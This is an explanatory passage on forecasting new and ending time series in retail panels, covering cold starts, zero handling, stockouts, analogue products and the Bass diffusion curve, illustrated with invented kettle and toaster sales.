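# Forecasting time series that have just begun or are about to end

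## How series begin and end, and what a forecaster knows at each point

A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same quantity at regular intervals, such as the weekly sales of a kettle or the hourly electricity use of a household. Forecasting it means estimating its future values. Most methods extrapolate, so they assume that the past of a series contains information about its future, as the textbook chapter *Know your time series* explains. A series that has just begun has almost no past to use, while one that is about to end may have a long past that leads to wrong forecasts.

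Organisations constantly face both problems because they rarely forecast one series by itself. They forecast a panel, a collection of time series handled together, such as the weekly sales of every item in a shop. Panels can be enormous. *Retail forecasting* (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2018) cites a figure of over one billion combinations of item and shop at Walmart. Panels also keep gaining and losing series as shops launch some products and drop others.

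In *A multi-series framework for demand forecasts in E-commerce*, Garnier and Belletoile (2019) studied the weekly sales of 99,305 products in 1,031 categories at the French online retailer Cdiscount over about four years. A large proportion of the products were on sale only briefly. Garnier and Belletoile assume that demand follows a mostly yearly cycle, but they seldom observe a whole cycle for any one product. When they compared their model with an established industry method, they had to leave out the first six weeks of each product's life because the established method could not produce forecasts for those weeks. These data come from one retailer with a fast-changing catalogue, which Garnier and Belletoile contrast with physical shops, where products turn over more slowly.

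The problem extends beyond products. An electricity supplier has to forecast the consumption of customers it connected last week. A new solar plant starts feeding the grid with no output record of its own. A buyer on an online marketplace places a first order and, some months later, a last one, usually without telling anyone it is the last. Shops can be new too, and Fildes and colleagues review a separate body of research on forecasting the sales of shops that have not opened yet.

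### A panel of four kettles

The table below gives the quarterly sales of four kettles in one shop. The figures are invented. A dash marks a quarter when the shop did not offer that kettle.

| Kettle | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on sale since Q1 2019 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 110 | 92 | 71 | 66 | 112 |
| B, new in Q1 2026 | – | – | – | – | 20 | 34 | 41 | 75 |
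| C, on sale since Q1 2021, withdrawn after Q3 2026 | 60 | 48 | 44 | 70 | 52 | 40 | 25 | – |
| D, replaces C from Q4 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 62 |
| All kettles | 150 | 118 | 109 | 180 | 164 | 145 | 132 | 249 |

Suppose the shop makes its forecast at the end of June 2026. That date is the forecast origin, and the forecaster knows no sales figures after it. If the forecast covers the next two quarters, its horizon is two, and the shop is trying to predict the figures in the last two columns.

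The active window of a series runs from its true start to its true end, including any periods without sales. Kettle C's window runs from the first quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2026. A zero inside the window would mean that the shop offered the kettle but sold none. This differs from a dash, though many sales records mix the two. Age is the number of periods since a series started. At the end of June 2026, kettle A is 30 quarters old and kettle B is two.

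### Cold starts and cold ends

A cold start is the task of forecasting a series that has no history, or too little to fit a model to it alone. The term comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, which has no ratings to work from when a user is new. Xie, Tank and colleagues (2018) applied it to time series in *A Unified Framework for Long Range and Cold Start Forecasting*, where their examples included newly created websites and newly seen pedestrians. Although the name was new to forecasting, marketing researchers had been fitting adoption curves to new products since Frank Bass published his model in 1969, which casts doubt on the paper's stated belief that nobody had addressed the problem directly before.

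Xie and colleagues used "cold start" only for series with no observations and "warm start" for series with a few. Later usage is often broader. Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *TMAML*, measure history in windows as long as the forecast horizon, and their cold starts include series with anywhere from zero to a small number of windows. The longest history is three 28-day windows (84 days) in their retail experiments and seven 24-hour windows (one week) in their electricity experiment. Whether a history is too short therefore depends on how quickly the series' patterns repeat and how far ahead the forecast has to reach.

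The opposite problem, a series that stops or may stop within the horizon, has no equally settled name. "Cold end" would mirror "cold start", but the literature mostly uses "obsolescence", "phase-out" or "end of life". "Obsolescence" is the usual word in work on spare parts, and the survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists the risk of obsolescence among the traits that distinguish spare parts from other goods. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* (2014) also applies the word to ordinary items that sell steadily. "Phase-out" suggests a planned withdrawal.

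"End of life" describes a span of time, not a moment. *End-of-Life Inventory Management Problem* (Ozyoruk, Erkip and Ararat, 2021) defines it as starting when the manufacturer stops making the product and ending when the last customer's warranty expires. The paper reports that electronics manufacturers may have to keep spare parts for 4 to 30 years after production stops. Sales of kettle C end in September 2026, but demand for its heating element is a separate series that may continue into the 2030s.

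### What the series alone can provide

*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the early life of a product into three phases. Before launch, the product has no history. Soon after launch, its history is short and noisy and usually does not reveal the shape of the life cycle. Conventional methods can extrapolate from the product's own history only in the third phase, well after launch. The paper studies computer chips and open AI models on the software platform GitHub. For the AI models, the series counts the stars that users give to a model's page, and a few releases attract most of the attention.

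A panel that loses members as well as gaining them needs a finer division, with stages for the end.

| Stage | Example | What a forecaster can estimate from the series alone |
|---|---|---|
| No observations | D in June 2026 | Nothing |
| A few observations | B in June 2026 | A rough level and a direction, but not the cause of the movement |
| One full seasonal cycle | B in December 2026 | The year's average level, and one noisy reading for each season, still mixed with growth |
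| Decline | C in June 2026 | The rate of decline against the same quarter a year before, but not the date of the last sale |
| Announced end | C, once the shop has set the date | The level of sales up to that date; the date itself comes from the shop's plans |
| Unannounced end | A, in any quarter | Nothing in advance; afterwards, a run of zeros that could also be a pause |

At the first stage, all of the forecaster's information has to come from outside the series. One source is static covariates, which are fixed facts about an item such as its category, brand or location. Another is an analogue, an earlier item whose history stands in for the new item's, as kettle C's might for kettle D's. Xie and colleagues state that forecasting an unobserved series is impossible without such external information.

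The end of a series poses a similar difficulty, although the forecaster may by then have years of data. A series ends only once, so kettle A's 30 quarters of data contain no example of it leaving the shop. The forecaster therefore can't use them to directly estimate its ending hazard, the probability that a series still active now ends in the next period, and has to rely on other items that have already left. Even a small hazard becomes substantial over several periods. At 5 per cent a quarter, the chance of surviving a full year is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

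A run of zeros also does not prove that a series has ended, because many items have intermittent demand, with many periods of zero between positive amounts. Among 1,373 household cleaning items at one UK retailer, Fildes and colleagues classed the daily sales of 861 as strongly intermittent. For most of that range, a few days without a sale would be no evidence that the series had ended.

### Season and growth in the first year

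Even after a full seasonal cycle, the third stage in the table, a new series is not quite an ordinary one. Suppose a product launches in July and sells 100 units, then 120, 140, 160, 180 and, in December, 200. Two forecasters could fit all six figures exactly and still disagree about the following July. One sees growth of 20 units a month and expects 340, while the other sees flat demand with a peak at Christmas and expects 100.

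A little algebra shows why no cleverer reading of the same figures can help. Write monthly sales as

$$y_t = a + bt + s_{m(t)} + e_t$$

where $a$ is the level, $b$ the growth per month, $s_{m(t)}$ the effect of the calendar month in which $t$ falls, and $e_t$ noise. In the first twelve months each calendar month occurs once. Take any number $c$, add it to the growth rate $b$, and subtract $ct$ from the seasonal effect of month $t$. The two changes cancel in every month of the first year, so the fit stays the same. But when the same calendar month comes round again, twelve months later, the two forecasts differ by $12c$. In the July example $c$ is 20, and the gap is 240 units. Requiring the seasonal effects to sum to zero does not help, since the level $a$ can absorb the difference. Nor does recording sales daily, because each day of the year still occurs only once.

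The thirteenth observation provides the first real evidence about growth because it falls in the same calendar month as the first. The difference $y_{13} - y_1$ equals $12b$ plus noise, where $b$ is the monthly growth, so the estimate of $b$ then rests on a single comparison between two noisy months.

Published minimums are a little higher. *Know your time series* gives 17 months of monthly data, or nine quarters of quarterly data, for seasonal exponential smoothing, a standard method that updates its estimates with each new observation. These figures come from Hyndman and Kostenko's *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (2007). With fewer observations, according to the summary in the journal Foresight (2007), the margins of error on the seasonal estimates would be infinite. Hyndman and Kostenko also warn that reaching the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates,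 and that noisier data need more observations, though no simple rule gives the number. The textbook chapter adds that, with too little data, a forecaster is much more likely to find a seasonal pattern that does not exist than to miss one that does.

Seasonality can sometimes be estimated from less than two years of data. *Seasonal decomposition of short time series* (Hyndman, 2018) takes 20 months of data and replaces the twelve separate monthly effects with a smooth wave, which needs as few as two parameters. This works because the assumption of smoothness makes up for the missing data, and because eight calendar months appear twice in the 20 months. It would help little with a six-month series, because the half of a smooth wave from trough to peak is nearly a straight line and so is hard to distinguish from growth.

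Kettle B is in this position, having sold 20 units and then 34. Kettle A's sales fell between the first and second quarters in both years, so if the two kettles have the same seasonal pattern, B's sales are growing, and by more than the rise from 20 to 34 shows. That inference may well be right, but it relies on A's record and on a judgement that the two kettles are alike.

### Two senses of "multiple origins"

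"Multiple origins" can mean two unrelated things in a panel, so it helps to call one a "start" and the other a "forecast origin". A start is when a series begins, which is the first quarter of 2026 for kettle B and the fourth quarter for kettle D. A forecast origin is a date on which the shop makes forecasts, such as the end of June or the end of December.

Items on sale at the same time differ in age because they launched at different times. In the last quarter of 2026, kettle A is 32 quarters old, kettle B is four and kettle D is one. All three sell in the Christmas season, but only D is in its launch period. A forecaster lines the series up by calendar date to study the effect of Christmas, and by age to study how kettles sell just after launch.

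The information a forecaster has about an item depends on the forecast origin, the date from which the forecast is made. In June, kettle C still has sales to come and kettle D has no history. By the end of December, C has no more sales to come and D has one observation. A rolling-origin test varies the origin by repeating the forecast from several past dates, each time using only the information available then.

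### Models, forecasts and errors

A forecaster fits a local model to a single series, and a global model to many series at once, then uses the global model to forecast each of them. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) describes the local approach as safer in one respect, because it does not assume that the series have anything in common. But on a short series even a basic linear model will fit the noise, and the forecaster must compensate by imposing prior knowledge by hand. A global model learns from the pooled data of the whole panel, but uses the same function for every series. Kettle D has no observations to fit a local model to. A global model can still forecast it, and that forecast can differ from those for other new items if the model's inputs include static covariates.

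Either sort of model can produce a point forecast, a single number for each future period, or quantile forecasts, which describe a range. If the 0.9 quantile for kettle D is 90 units, the forecaster puts the chance of selling 90 or fewer at 90 per cent. Quantiles matter more than usual at the start of a series because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, two products with similar early sales can peak at very different times and heights.

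Four measures of error recur in the literature on these problems:

- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and outcome, so that with sales of 8, forecasts of 6 and 10 are equally wrong.
- The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each of those distances by the actual value before averaging, and is undefined when an actual value is zero.
- The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the square root of the average squared error after division by the average squared error that a naive forecast, such as repeating the previous value, makes on the series' own history.
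- The weighted quantile loss (WQL) adds up the penalties on the quantile forecasts and divides by the total of the actual values.

The last of these deliberately penalizes forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high. For the 0.9 quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which sales exceed the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which they fall short. Published figures for this measure are not always comparable. The forecasting software AutoGluon pools all series before dividing, which gives large sellers more weight. Janssens and colleagues compute the loss for each series and take a plain average, so a new item with tiny sales counts as much as any other.

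## Preparing records in which items appear and disappear

A till records only purchases, so an item has no entry on a day when nobody bought it, whether or not it was available. Posch, Truden and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Food and Beverage Sales in Staff*, forecast the sales of dishes at a restaurant and a staff canteen from till records alone. They list three reasons for a missing entry: the restaurant was closed, the dish was off the menu (by choice or because the kitchen had run out), or nobody ordered it. They store a zero only when nobody ordered the dish and a missing value in the other two cases, because false zeros can make a model fit worse, especially when closures are irregular.

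A panel with turnover adds two more possibilities. The item may not have launched yet, or the shop may already have withdrawn it.

### Telling the zeros apart

The forecaster can sort the zeros by asking the following questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

| Question | Record that answers it | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Does the date fall before the launch or after the withdrawal? | Launch and withdrawal dates | No row at all |
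| Was the shop closed, or the data feed incomplete? | Opening calendar, feed log | Missing |
| Was the item off the shop's list for a while? | Listings, or prices | Missing |
| Was the item out of stock? | Stock records | Missing, with a stockout label |
| None of these | – | Zero |

A forecaster who checks an item's stock before checking whether it has launched would label the whole period before the launch as a stockout, because an item that has not launched has no stock.

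If a shop keeps no list of the items it offered, its price records can be used instead. The M5 competition, a forecasting contest on Walmart's daily sales, supplied a weekly price for each item in each shop. According to R Documentation's *tiny_m5*, a missing price means the product was not sold that week.

Stock records need the most care because a stockout can also occur in a period with recorded sales. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. after selling 100 units, although customers wanted 200. Such sales are censored, meaning that they give only a minimum for demand. In the paper's hourly data from 898 shops of a Chinese grocer, fewer than 2 per cent of items were out of stock after the 6 a.m. delivery, but 26 per cent were by 8 p.m. Daily totals would not reveal most of these stockouts, so the stockout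 label should include periods when the item was available for only part of the time.

### When the records are missing

Many organisations have only sales data, and inferring from a run of zero sales that an item has been withdrawn is a statistical problem in itself. Posch and colleagues assume that the restaurant was open on any day it sold something, and that a dish had left the menu if it went 60 days or more without a sale. The first rule is fairly safe, but the second can go wrong for slow sellers, since an item that sells at random once a month on average has about a 14 per cent chance of selling nothing in any given 60 days.

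For items that sell faster, the usual level of sales helps distinguish real zeros from missing data. *Sales Demand Forecast in E-commerce using a Long Short-Term Memory Neural Network* (2019) addresses "fake" zeros caused by failed data transfers. Its rule takes an item's smallest non-zero sales in the past six months and, if that figure exceeds a chosen threshold, treats the item's zeros as missing. For example, if an item otherwise sells at least 40 units a day, a zero is probably an error. There was no record of which zeros were genuine, so the rule may also have removed some real ones.

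When an item's launch date is missing, forecasters usually start its history at the first sale. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) does this with the M5 data, and about 60 per cent of the remaining daily figures are still zeros. Starting at the first sale overstates the sales rate of slow-selling items. If an item sells one unit in its fourth week and one in its eighth, its true rate is 2/8, or 0.25 a week, but a history that starts at the first sale covers only five weeks and gives 2/5, or 0.4.

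### Zeros before the start and after the end

Suppose an item launched eight weeks ago and has sold 12 units a week since. If the forecaster's table covers a full year for every item, and the software fills the 44 weeks before the launch with zeros, the item's average weekly sales drop from 12 to 96/52, or about 1.8. A store that ordered stock based on that average would sell out in the first day or two of the week.

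Adding zeros after an item has ended can distort forecasts for other items. Suppose an item sold 12 a week until the shop withdrew it eight weeks ago. A forecast of zero for that item is now correct, but its history is still useful as an analogue for a replacement and as training data for a global model. With eight zeros added, its average over the last 13 weeks is 60/13, or about 4.6, and a replacement forecast that starts from this figure starts more than 60 per cent too low. The history should stop at the withdrawal, with the end date in a separate column for later use in estimating ending hazards.

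Software defaults often prevent the mistake of filling in data before an item's first record, but not the mistake of filling it in after the last. *Time-series datasets format and missing values filling methods*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a tool that by default adds zeros within an item's history and after its last record, but not before its first. A gap-filling function from the forecasting-software company Nixtla adds rows from each series' start to the last date in the panel. The equivalent function in the R package tsibble stops at each series' last record and inserts missing values, as R Documentation's *Turn implicit missing values into explicit missing values* explains. However, AWS warns that missing values can make forecasts too high by obscuring periods when an item was available and nobody bought it.

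Filling gaps can change a panel drastically. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, studied a large retailer in south-eastern Europe where about 30 per cent of products disappeared during the training period. Of 70,201 series, 6,966 had more than 730 daily values. After a neural network had filled the gaps with estimates, 69,442 did. LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, then did much worse. In the version trained on each product group separately, scaled error (RMSSE) rose from 0.758 to 1.205. Three neural forecasting models trained on the whole category improved, perhaps because they could use only series with at least 730 values and filling gave them about ten times as many.

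### Masking stockouts or estimating the lost sales

Inside the active window, the forecaster can either mask a stockout, by treating sales on those days as missing, or estimate what the shop would have sold. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017) gives an example of masking for one item. When the model treated the stockout days as zero sales, its forecast fell to zero. Masking those days corrected the forecast and widened the range of uncertainty over the gap.

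Masking stockouts tends to discard busy hours. Wang and colleagues found that stockouts were more common with deeper discounts and rain, both of which bring in more orders. Instead of masking, they kept the observed sales for hours when an item was in stock and used a model to estimate demand in the rest. Forecasts based on the repaired series were 2.73 per cent more accurate, and the average underestimate shrank from 7.37 per cent to almost nothing. Since nobody can observe true demand during a stockout, they tested the repair by hiding sales from hours when the item had been available.

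Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) are more cautious in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales. A stock record alone is not enough to tell how many sales a shop lost, so they store the stockout label and leave any estimate to a separate model that needs its own tests.

The winner of the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge used masking. Contestants placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of item and shop, and paid for both lost sales and leftover stock. Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, reports that 43 per cent of the weekly sales figures were zero. Items were out of stock in 10.6 per cent of weeks, always with zero sales, so about a quarter of the zeros were stockouts.

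Szabłowski replaced those zeros with missing values before calculating anything else, so that every moving average, trend and past value in the model's inputs came from weeks when the item was in stock. This left gaps in the inputs, which the model, a set of decision trees, might have treated as a signal. Szabłowski therefore filled them with the item's own median or, failing that, the median of the whole panel.

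Items that started late needed one more adjustment. The model divided sales by an estimate of each item's yearly level, normally 53 times its average over the in-stock weeks of the past 53. For items with fewer than 45 such weeks, Szabłowski used the average so far. The eight-week-old item selling 12 a week would get a yearly level of 636, whereas padding its history with zeros would give 96. The complete system cut costs by 13.2 per cent against the competition's benchmark, but that figure also reflects the ordering rule and the rest of the model, so it does not measure the masking's contribution alone.

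### Aligning by age and by calendar date

Each remaining row needs both the calendar date and the item's age, because seasonal effects depend on the date, while launch effects, such as the slow spread of awareness or an early rush of enthusiasts, depend on age. A forecaster who uses only one will mistake seasonal effects for launch effects, or the reverse.

Kettle B shows the difference. The seasonal factors below are kettle A's sales in each quarter of 2025 divided by its quarterly average for that year.

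| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle B's sales | 20 | 34 | 41 | 75 |
| Seasonal factor from kettle A | 1.075 | 0.836 | 0.776 | 1.313 |
| Kettle B's sales divided by the factor | 19 | 41 | 53 | 57 |

Growth is levelling off once the seasonal effect is removed, although the raw sales seem to rise sharply at the end of the year. If the two kettles share a seasonal pattern, B's launch is nearly over, and the shop should not expect another jump next quarter like the one from 41 to 75.

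Forecasters usually estimate seasonal effects from established items aligned by date, divide those effects out, and then align the new items by age to find a typical launch curve. A global model can do both at once if its inputs include both date and age. The models in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* receive calendar data and the number of days since the first sale. Neither approach can separate the effects of season and age if every item in the panel launches in the same month and none lasts more than a year, because all items on sale at any given date are then about the same age.

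### Stocking the shops

A manufacturer usually sees the orders that shops place rather than what customers buy. At a launch, each shop first has to fill its shelves. Suppose 200 shops each take 10 units in the first week and then reorder the two units a week that they sell. Over eight weeks the manufacturer ships 2,000 + 7 × 400 = 4,800 units, while customers buy 3,200. Shipments therefore average 600 a week, while demand is 400. Shipments also fall from 2,000 to 400 after the first week, even though demand is steady.

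Sales data from the shops' tills avoid the problem. Without them, the manufacturer can mark each shop's opening order and leave it out of the demand history. It should also record how many shops stock the item, since each new shop places its own opening order. When the item is withdrawn, shipments understate demand instead, because the shops stop reordering and sell what they have. Shipments therefore reach zero about five weeks before the last customer buys the item.

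### Linking a replacement to its predecessor

Joining two histories makes sense when the new item serves the same buyers for the same purpose, most clearly when a product gets a new item code because its packaging changed. Planning software supports such links. AWS (2023) calls the result a "surrogate history" and lets planners set how much of the old record to use. It recommends using a similar established product for any item with less than two years of sales. In SAP's *Planning Product Lifecycles*, the forecasting engine uses the history of one or more reference products instead of the new product's own, though planners can include the new product's history by adding it as a reference to itself.

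The old sales may need rescaling first. If the new pack holds twice as much, the forecaster should convert both series to the same unit. If the replacement goes into half as many shops, the forecaster should scale the old sales down. Any trend also needs to be carried forward. Kettle C sold 70 units in the last quarter of 2025, but its sales in the first half of 2026 were 15 per cent below those of a year earlier. Applying that decline gives a forecast of about 60 for kettle D's first quarter, and D sold 62. The calculation should exclude C's third quarter, when sales were falling as the withdrawal approached.

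If both items stay active in the system, the forecast counts the same customers twice. C would keep its forecast of 60 and D would get another 60. Anaplan's planning software has a setting that subtracts the transferred demand from the old product. With the setting off, it treats the new product's demand as additional. When the two items overlap for a while, it is safer to forecast their combined sales and divide the total, with shares that add up to 100 per cent in every period.

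Often nobody has recorded the link. In *Practical demand forecasting*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, van Someren (2022) tried to recover such links from sales data. The candidates for each new product came from the same product group, had sold for at least six months before its launch, and had ended between 12 months before the launch and six months after. The method then forecast four months of the new product's sales, starting four months after launch, with and without each candidate's history. A candidate qualified if its history significantly improved the forecast. If several qualified, the best version of the method chose the one with characteristics most similar to the new product's.

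On simulated panels with known links, that version scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means finding every link and no false ones. Real data were harder. Of 300 products from a fish-feed manufacturer, 24 launched during the detection period, and the method found predecessors for five of them. Using these links reduced the weighted percentage error of a standard seasonal model from 0.834 to 0.759, while the sales department's forecasts had an error of 0.903.

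The method needs eight months of sales, by which time much of the benefit of a link has gone. For products that had only just launched, van Someren trained a second model on the links already found and used it to guess each product's predecessor. It did well in the simulations, but on the fish-feed data its first-month errors were about twice as large as those from forecasting zero, or more. Van Someren's explanation, which is probably right, is that five examples were too few to learn from. A company can avoid this guessing by recording each replacement when it happens.

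### Keeping status records as they stood

Launch and withdrawal dates change. If the shop decides in July 2026 to withdraw kettle C at the end of December, then in August changes the date to the end of September, a table that holds only the latest date will show September. Anyone who later uses that table to rerun the June forecast will give the model information that nobody had in June, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy.

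Kazemzadeh and Naderi store two times for every entry: when an event happened and when the forecasting system received the information. A correction adds a new version and leaves the old one in place. They handle promotions, regional boundaries and late corrections to invoices the same way. They developed the design using only synthetic data and do not claim that it improves accuracy, but without dated records, nobody can reconstruct what information a past forecast could have used.

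### How planning software uses the dates

AWS's *Product lifecycle* describes a planning system that by default starts an item's forecast on its launch date and stops it on its discontinuation date. If both dates are missing, the forecast covers the entire planning horizon, so the plan can include demand for items that have been withdrawn or haven't launched yet. Even with a launch date, a new item without a history or a linked product has a forecast that starts at a default value of zero, which applies for three periods unless the planner changes it.

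Oracle's *How You Stop Forecasts from a Product Discontinuation Date* gives similar rules. A forecast with no end date runs to the end of the horizon. If the date falls inside a period, the software moves it to the beginning of that period. In a monthly plan, an item discontinued on 20 September gets no forecast for September, though it may sell for nearly three weeks that month. If customers have different end dates but the plan does not forecast them separately, the latest date applies to all.

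Some systems also let planners taper the forecast. In SAP's example, a phase-out profile falls from 90 to 70, 50, 40 and then 20. The profile changes the forecast if its dates are in the future and the demand history if they are in the past. A planner who entered last year's date by mistake would therefore scale down real sales and leave the forecast without its taper.

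## Forecasting an item before its first observation

Many new items have no predecessor whose history they can take over, so the forecaster has to work from less direct evidence. It helps to split the task in two. The level is how much the item will sell in total over some period, and the shape is how those sales spread over time. Forecast sales in week $t$ are then

$$\hat{y}_t = m\,s_t$$

where $m$ is the total and $s_t$ is the share of it that falls in week $t$, so that the shares add up to 1.

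Errors in the two parts have different consequences. If $m$ is 50 per cent too high, every weekly forecast is too, and the shop ends the season with unsold stock. If only the shares are wrong, the forecast is too high in some weeks and too low in others, and stock left over from a slow week can often meet demand in a later one. The two parts also need different evidence. For example, two toasters may both sell fastest in their first month, even though one sells ten times as many as the other because it is cheaper and more shops stock it.

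Before launch, forecasters estimate $m$ and $s_t$ mainly from analogues, static covariates or an assumed life-cycle curve. Most newer methods combine them.

### Analogues

In an invented example, a retailer is about to launch a toaster and chooses three earlier toasters as analogues. The forecaster lines up their sales histories by age, removes seasonal effects and adjusts for any difference in the number of shops selling them. The forecaster then divides each toaster's weekly sales by its 26-week total to find the share sold each week. On average, 6 per cent of sales fell in week one. Multiplying that share by each of the three totals gives three possible figures for the new toaster's first-week sales.

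| Analogue | Sales in 26 weeks | 6 per cent of that |
|---|---|---|
| First toaster | 400 | 24 |
| Second toaster | 600 | 36 |
| Third toaster | 1,100 | 66 |

The median gives a central forecast of 36 units, with a range from 24 to 66. The average total of 700 would give 42, because the best seller pulls it up. The median is the better choice for a typical launch, but a shop that orders for hundreds of launches at once should add up the averages, since a sum of medians would leave out much of what the few big successes will sell.

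The range of 24 to 66 units understates the uncertainty. If the new toaster is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, it has a one in four chance of selling less than all three analogues and a one in four chance of selling more than all three, so the range has only a 50 per cent chance of containing the outcome. By the same reasoning, a range from the lowest to the highest analogue needs 19 analogues to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the outcome. These calculations also treat the 6 per cent first-week share as certain. If the share could be anywhere from 4 to 8 per cent, the range widens to 16 to 88 units.

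Fildes and colleagues speculate that analogy is the formal method retailers use most often for new products. They found little evidence on how well it works. Companies' forecasts of the market for their own new products have in some cases missed by more than 50 per cent over two years or longer, but the studies behind that figure date from 1967 and 2002, and retailers usually need forecasts for much shorter periods. Most evaluations also leave out the retailer's decisions about whether to stock the item and how much to order. A new toaster also takes some of its sales from the toasters already on the shelf, an effect that Fildes and colleagues think retailers seldom model formally.

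### How hindsight flatters the choice

Good analogues are easy to choose once the outcome is known. Suppose the new toaster goes on to sell 1,000 units. The third analogue, which sold 1,100, now seems the obvious choice, and a forecast based on it would have been 10 per cent too high. The forecast the shop could have made before the launch, 600, was 40 per cent too low. Anyone who tests the method on past launches and knows the outcomes when choosing the analogues will get an error close to 10 per cent.

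The list of candidates can mislead too. A planner who looks for toasters with 26 weeks of sales will miss any that were withdrawn sooner. If the shop had launched two more and withdrawn them after sales of 60 and 90, the median of all five totals would be 400 instead of 600. Planners also remember successes better than failures, and they may want the product to succeed. O'Reilly's *New Product Forecasting*, a chapter in a book on forecasting software, warns that teams who have invested time and money in a product may overestimate its chances.

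The remedy is to choose analogues by a rule fixed before looking at any outcomes, such as "the ten most recent launches in the same category and price band, including withdrawn items", and to apply the same rule to every past launch in the test. A planner who prefers judgement can instead write down the chosen analogues, with reasons, before the item goes on sale.

### Static covariates

A regression on static covariates uses all past launches instead of a chosen few. The forecaster models the logarithm of each past item's total from the item's characteristics, then applies the model to the new item. Because the model uses logarithms, each characteristic multiplies the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts 500 units in 26 weeks for a basic kettle, and multiplies this by 1.4 for stainless steel and by 0.6 for a price above £60. The forecast for an expensive steel kettle is then 500 × 1.4 ×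 0.6 = 420 units, even if the shop has never sold one.

That is both the main advantage over analogues and the main risk. Buyers of expensive kettles may care much more about steel than other buyers do, in which case the multipliers do not simply combine. A brand the shop has never stocked has no multiplier. The forecast of 420 is a median. If the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average outcome is about 13 per cent higher, or 476.

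Every covariate must be available at the forecast origin. A planned price qualifies, but the average price over the item's life does not, because it includes later markdowns. Customer reviews don't qualify either, because they are written only after the item goes on sale. People can search online for an item earlier than that, and Fildes and colleagues cite work in which searches before release helped to forecast films' initial takings. They also cite a review, with tests on computer games, which found that any benefit from such online data lasts about a month at most.

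Covariates can predict shape as well as level. Xie and colleagues built an early model of this kind to forecast seasonal profiles, meaning the pattern of a series over a whole year. They cut each series into years and placed every year in its own column of a large table, so that five years of one series became five examples of its pattern. They then modelled column $i$ as

$$Y_i = f(\phi_i) + L R_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

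where $\phi_i$ holds the covariates, $f$ is a regression that predicts a full year from them, $b$ is an average profile and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The term $L R_i$ captures patterns that many columns share but the covariates do not explain. $L$ holds a few such patterns and $R_i$ the weight of each in column $i$. A new series has no data from which to estimate those weights, so its forecast comes from $f(\phi_i) + b$ alone.

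The difficulty is the number of covariates, which ran to tens of thousands in Xie and colleagues' data. With 20,000 covariates and 365 days, an ordinary regression would need 7.3 million coefficients. Their simplest solution was to compress the covariates into a few numbers and predict the year from those, which takes about 102,000 coefficients if there are five numbers. They also tried smooth curves and a neural network for $f$. In their experiments on Wikipedia page views and Google's estimates of flu activity, the compression was crucial to accuracy, while the shared patterns helped most once part of a year was available.

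The model aligns series by calendar date, so it can predict that a page about skiing will get more visits in winter. It does not represent the effect of a launch, so for a new pair of skis, a forecaster would have to combine the seasonal profile with a second curve based on time since launch.

### The Bass curve

A life-cycle curve supplies the whole shape from a few parameters. The best known is Bass's 1969 curve for first purchases of durable goods. It assumes that some people buy on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers influence them. Let $F(t)$ be the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought by time $t$. The rate of buying among those who have not yet bought is

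$$\frac{F'(t)}{1-F(t)} = p + qF(t)$$

where $p$ is the coefficient of innovation and $q$ the coefficient of imitation. The third parameter is $m$, the total number of eventual buyers, so sales at time $t$ are $mF'(t)$. Solving the equation from $F(0)=0$ gives

$$F(t) = \frac{1-e^{-(p+q)t}}{1+(q/p)\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

Sales rise as the number of earlier buyers grows, then fall as the pool of remaining buyers shrinks. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the peak comes at

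$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q}$$

and otherwise sales are highest at launch. Take $p=0.002$ and $q=0.0524$ per month. Then $q/p$ is 26.2, its logarithm is 3.266, and dividing by 0.0544 gives a peak at month 60. By then 48 per cent of eventual buyers have bought. In a market of 100,000, sales start at about 200 a month and reach about 1,410 at the peak.

These monthly values correspond to 0.024 and 0.629 per year. A planner who put the annual values into a monthly model would move the peak from month 60 to month 5. The peak's timing is also sensitive to $p$, which is hard to judge before launch. Halving $p$ to 0.001 delays the peak to month 74.

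Before launch, all three parameters have to be estimated from other data, usually by fitting the curve to similar products and transferring the values. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2011) tested this method on consumer electronics in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*. Fildes and colleagues cite their work as evidence that suitable analogues are hard to identify, although retailers with many past launches may find it easier. The curve also has uses outside retail. Goldsmith and Sachs (2025), in *Spare Part Demand Forecasting In Every Phase*, describe a similar rise, peak and long decline in demand for a car maker's spare parts.

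### Why early estimates of the curve are unstable

It might seem that a few months of sales would settle the parameters. They usually do not, because the early part of the curve contains almost no information about the size of the market. Writing $N$ for the number of buyers so far, sales are

$$mp + (q-p)N - \frac{q}{m}N^2$$

A forecaster can estimate the product $mp$ and the difference $q-p$ from the first two terms. Only the last term can distinguish a large market from a small one, and it is tiny while $N$ is small compared with $m$.

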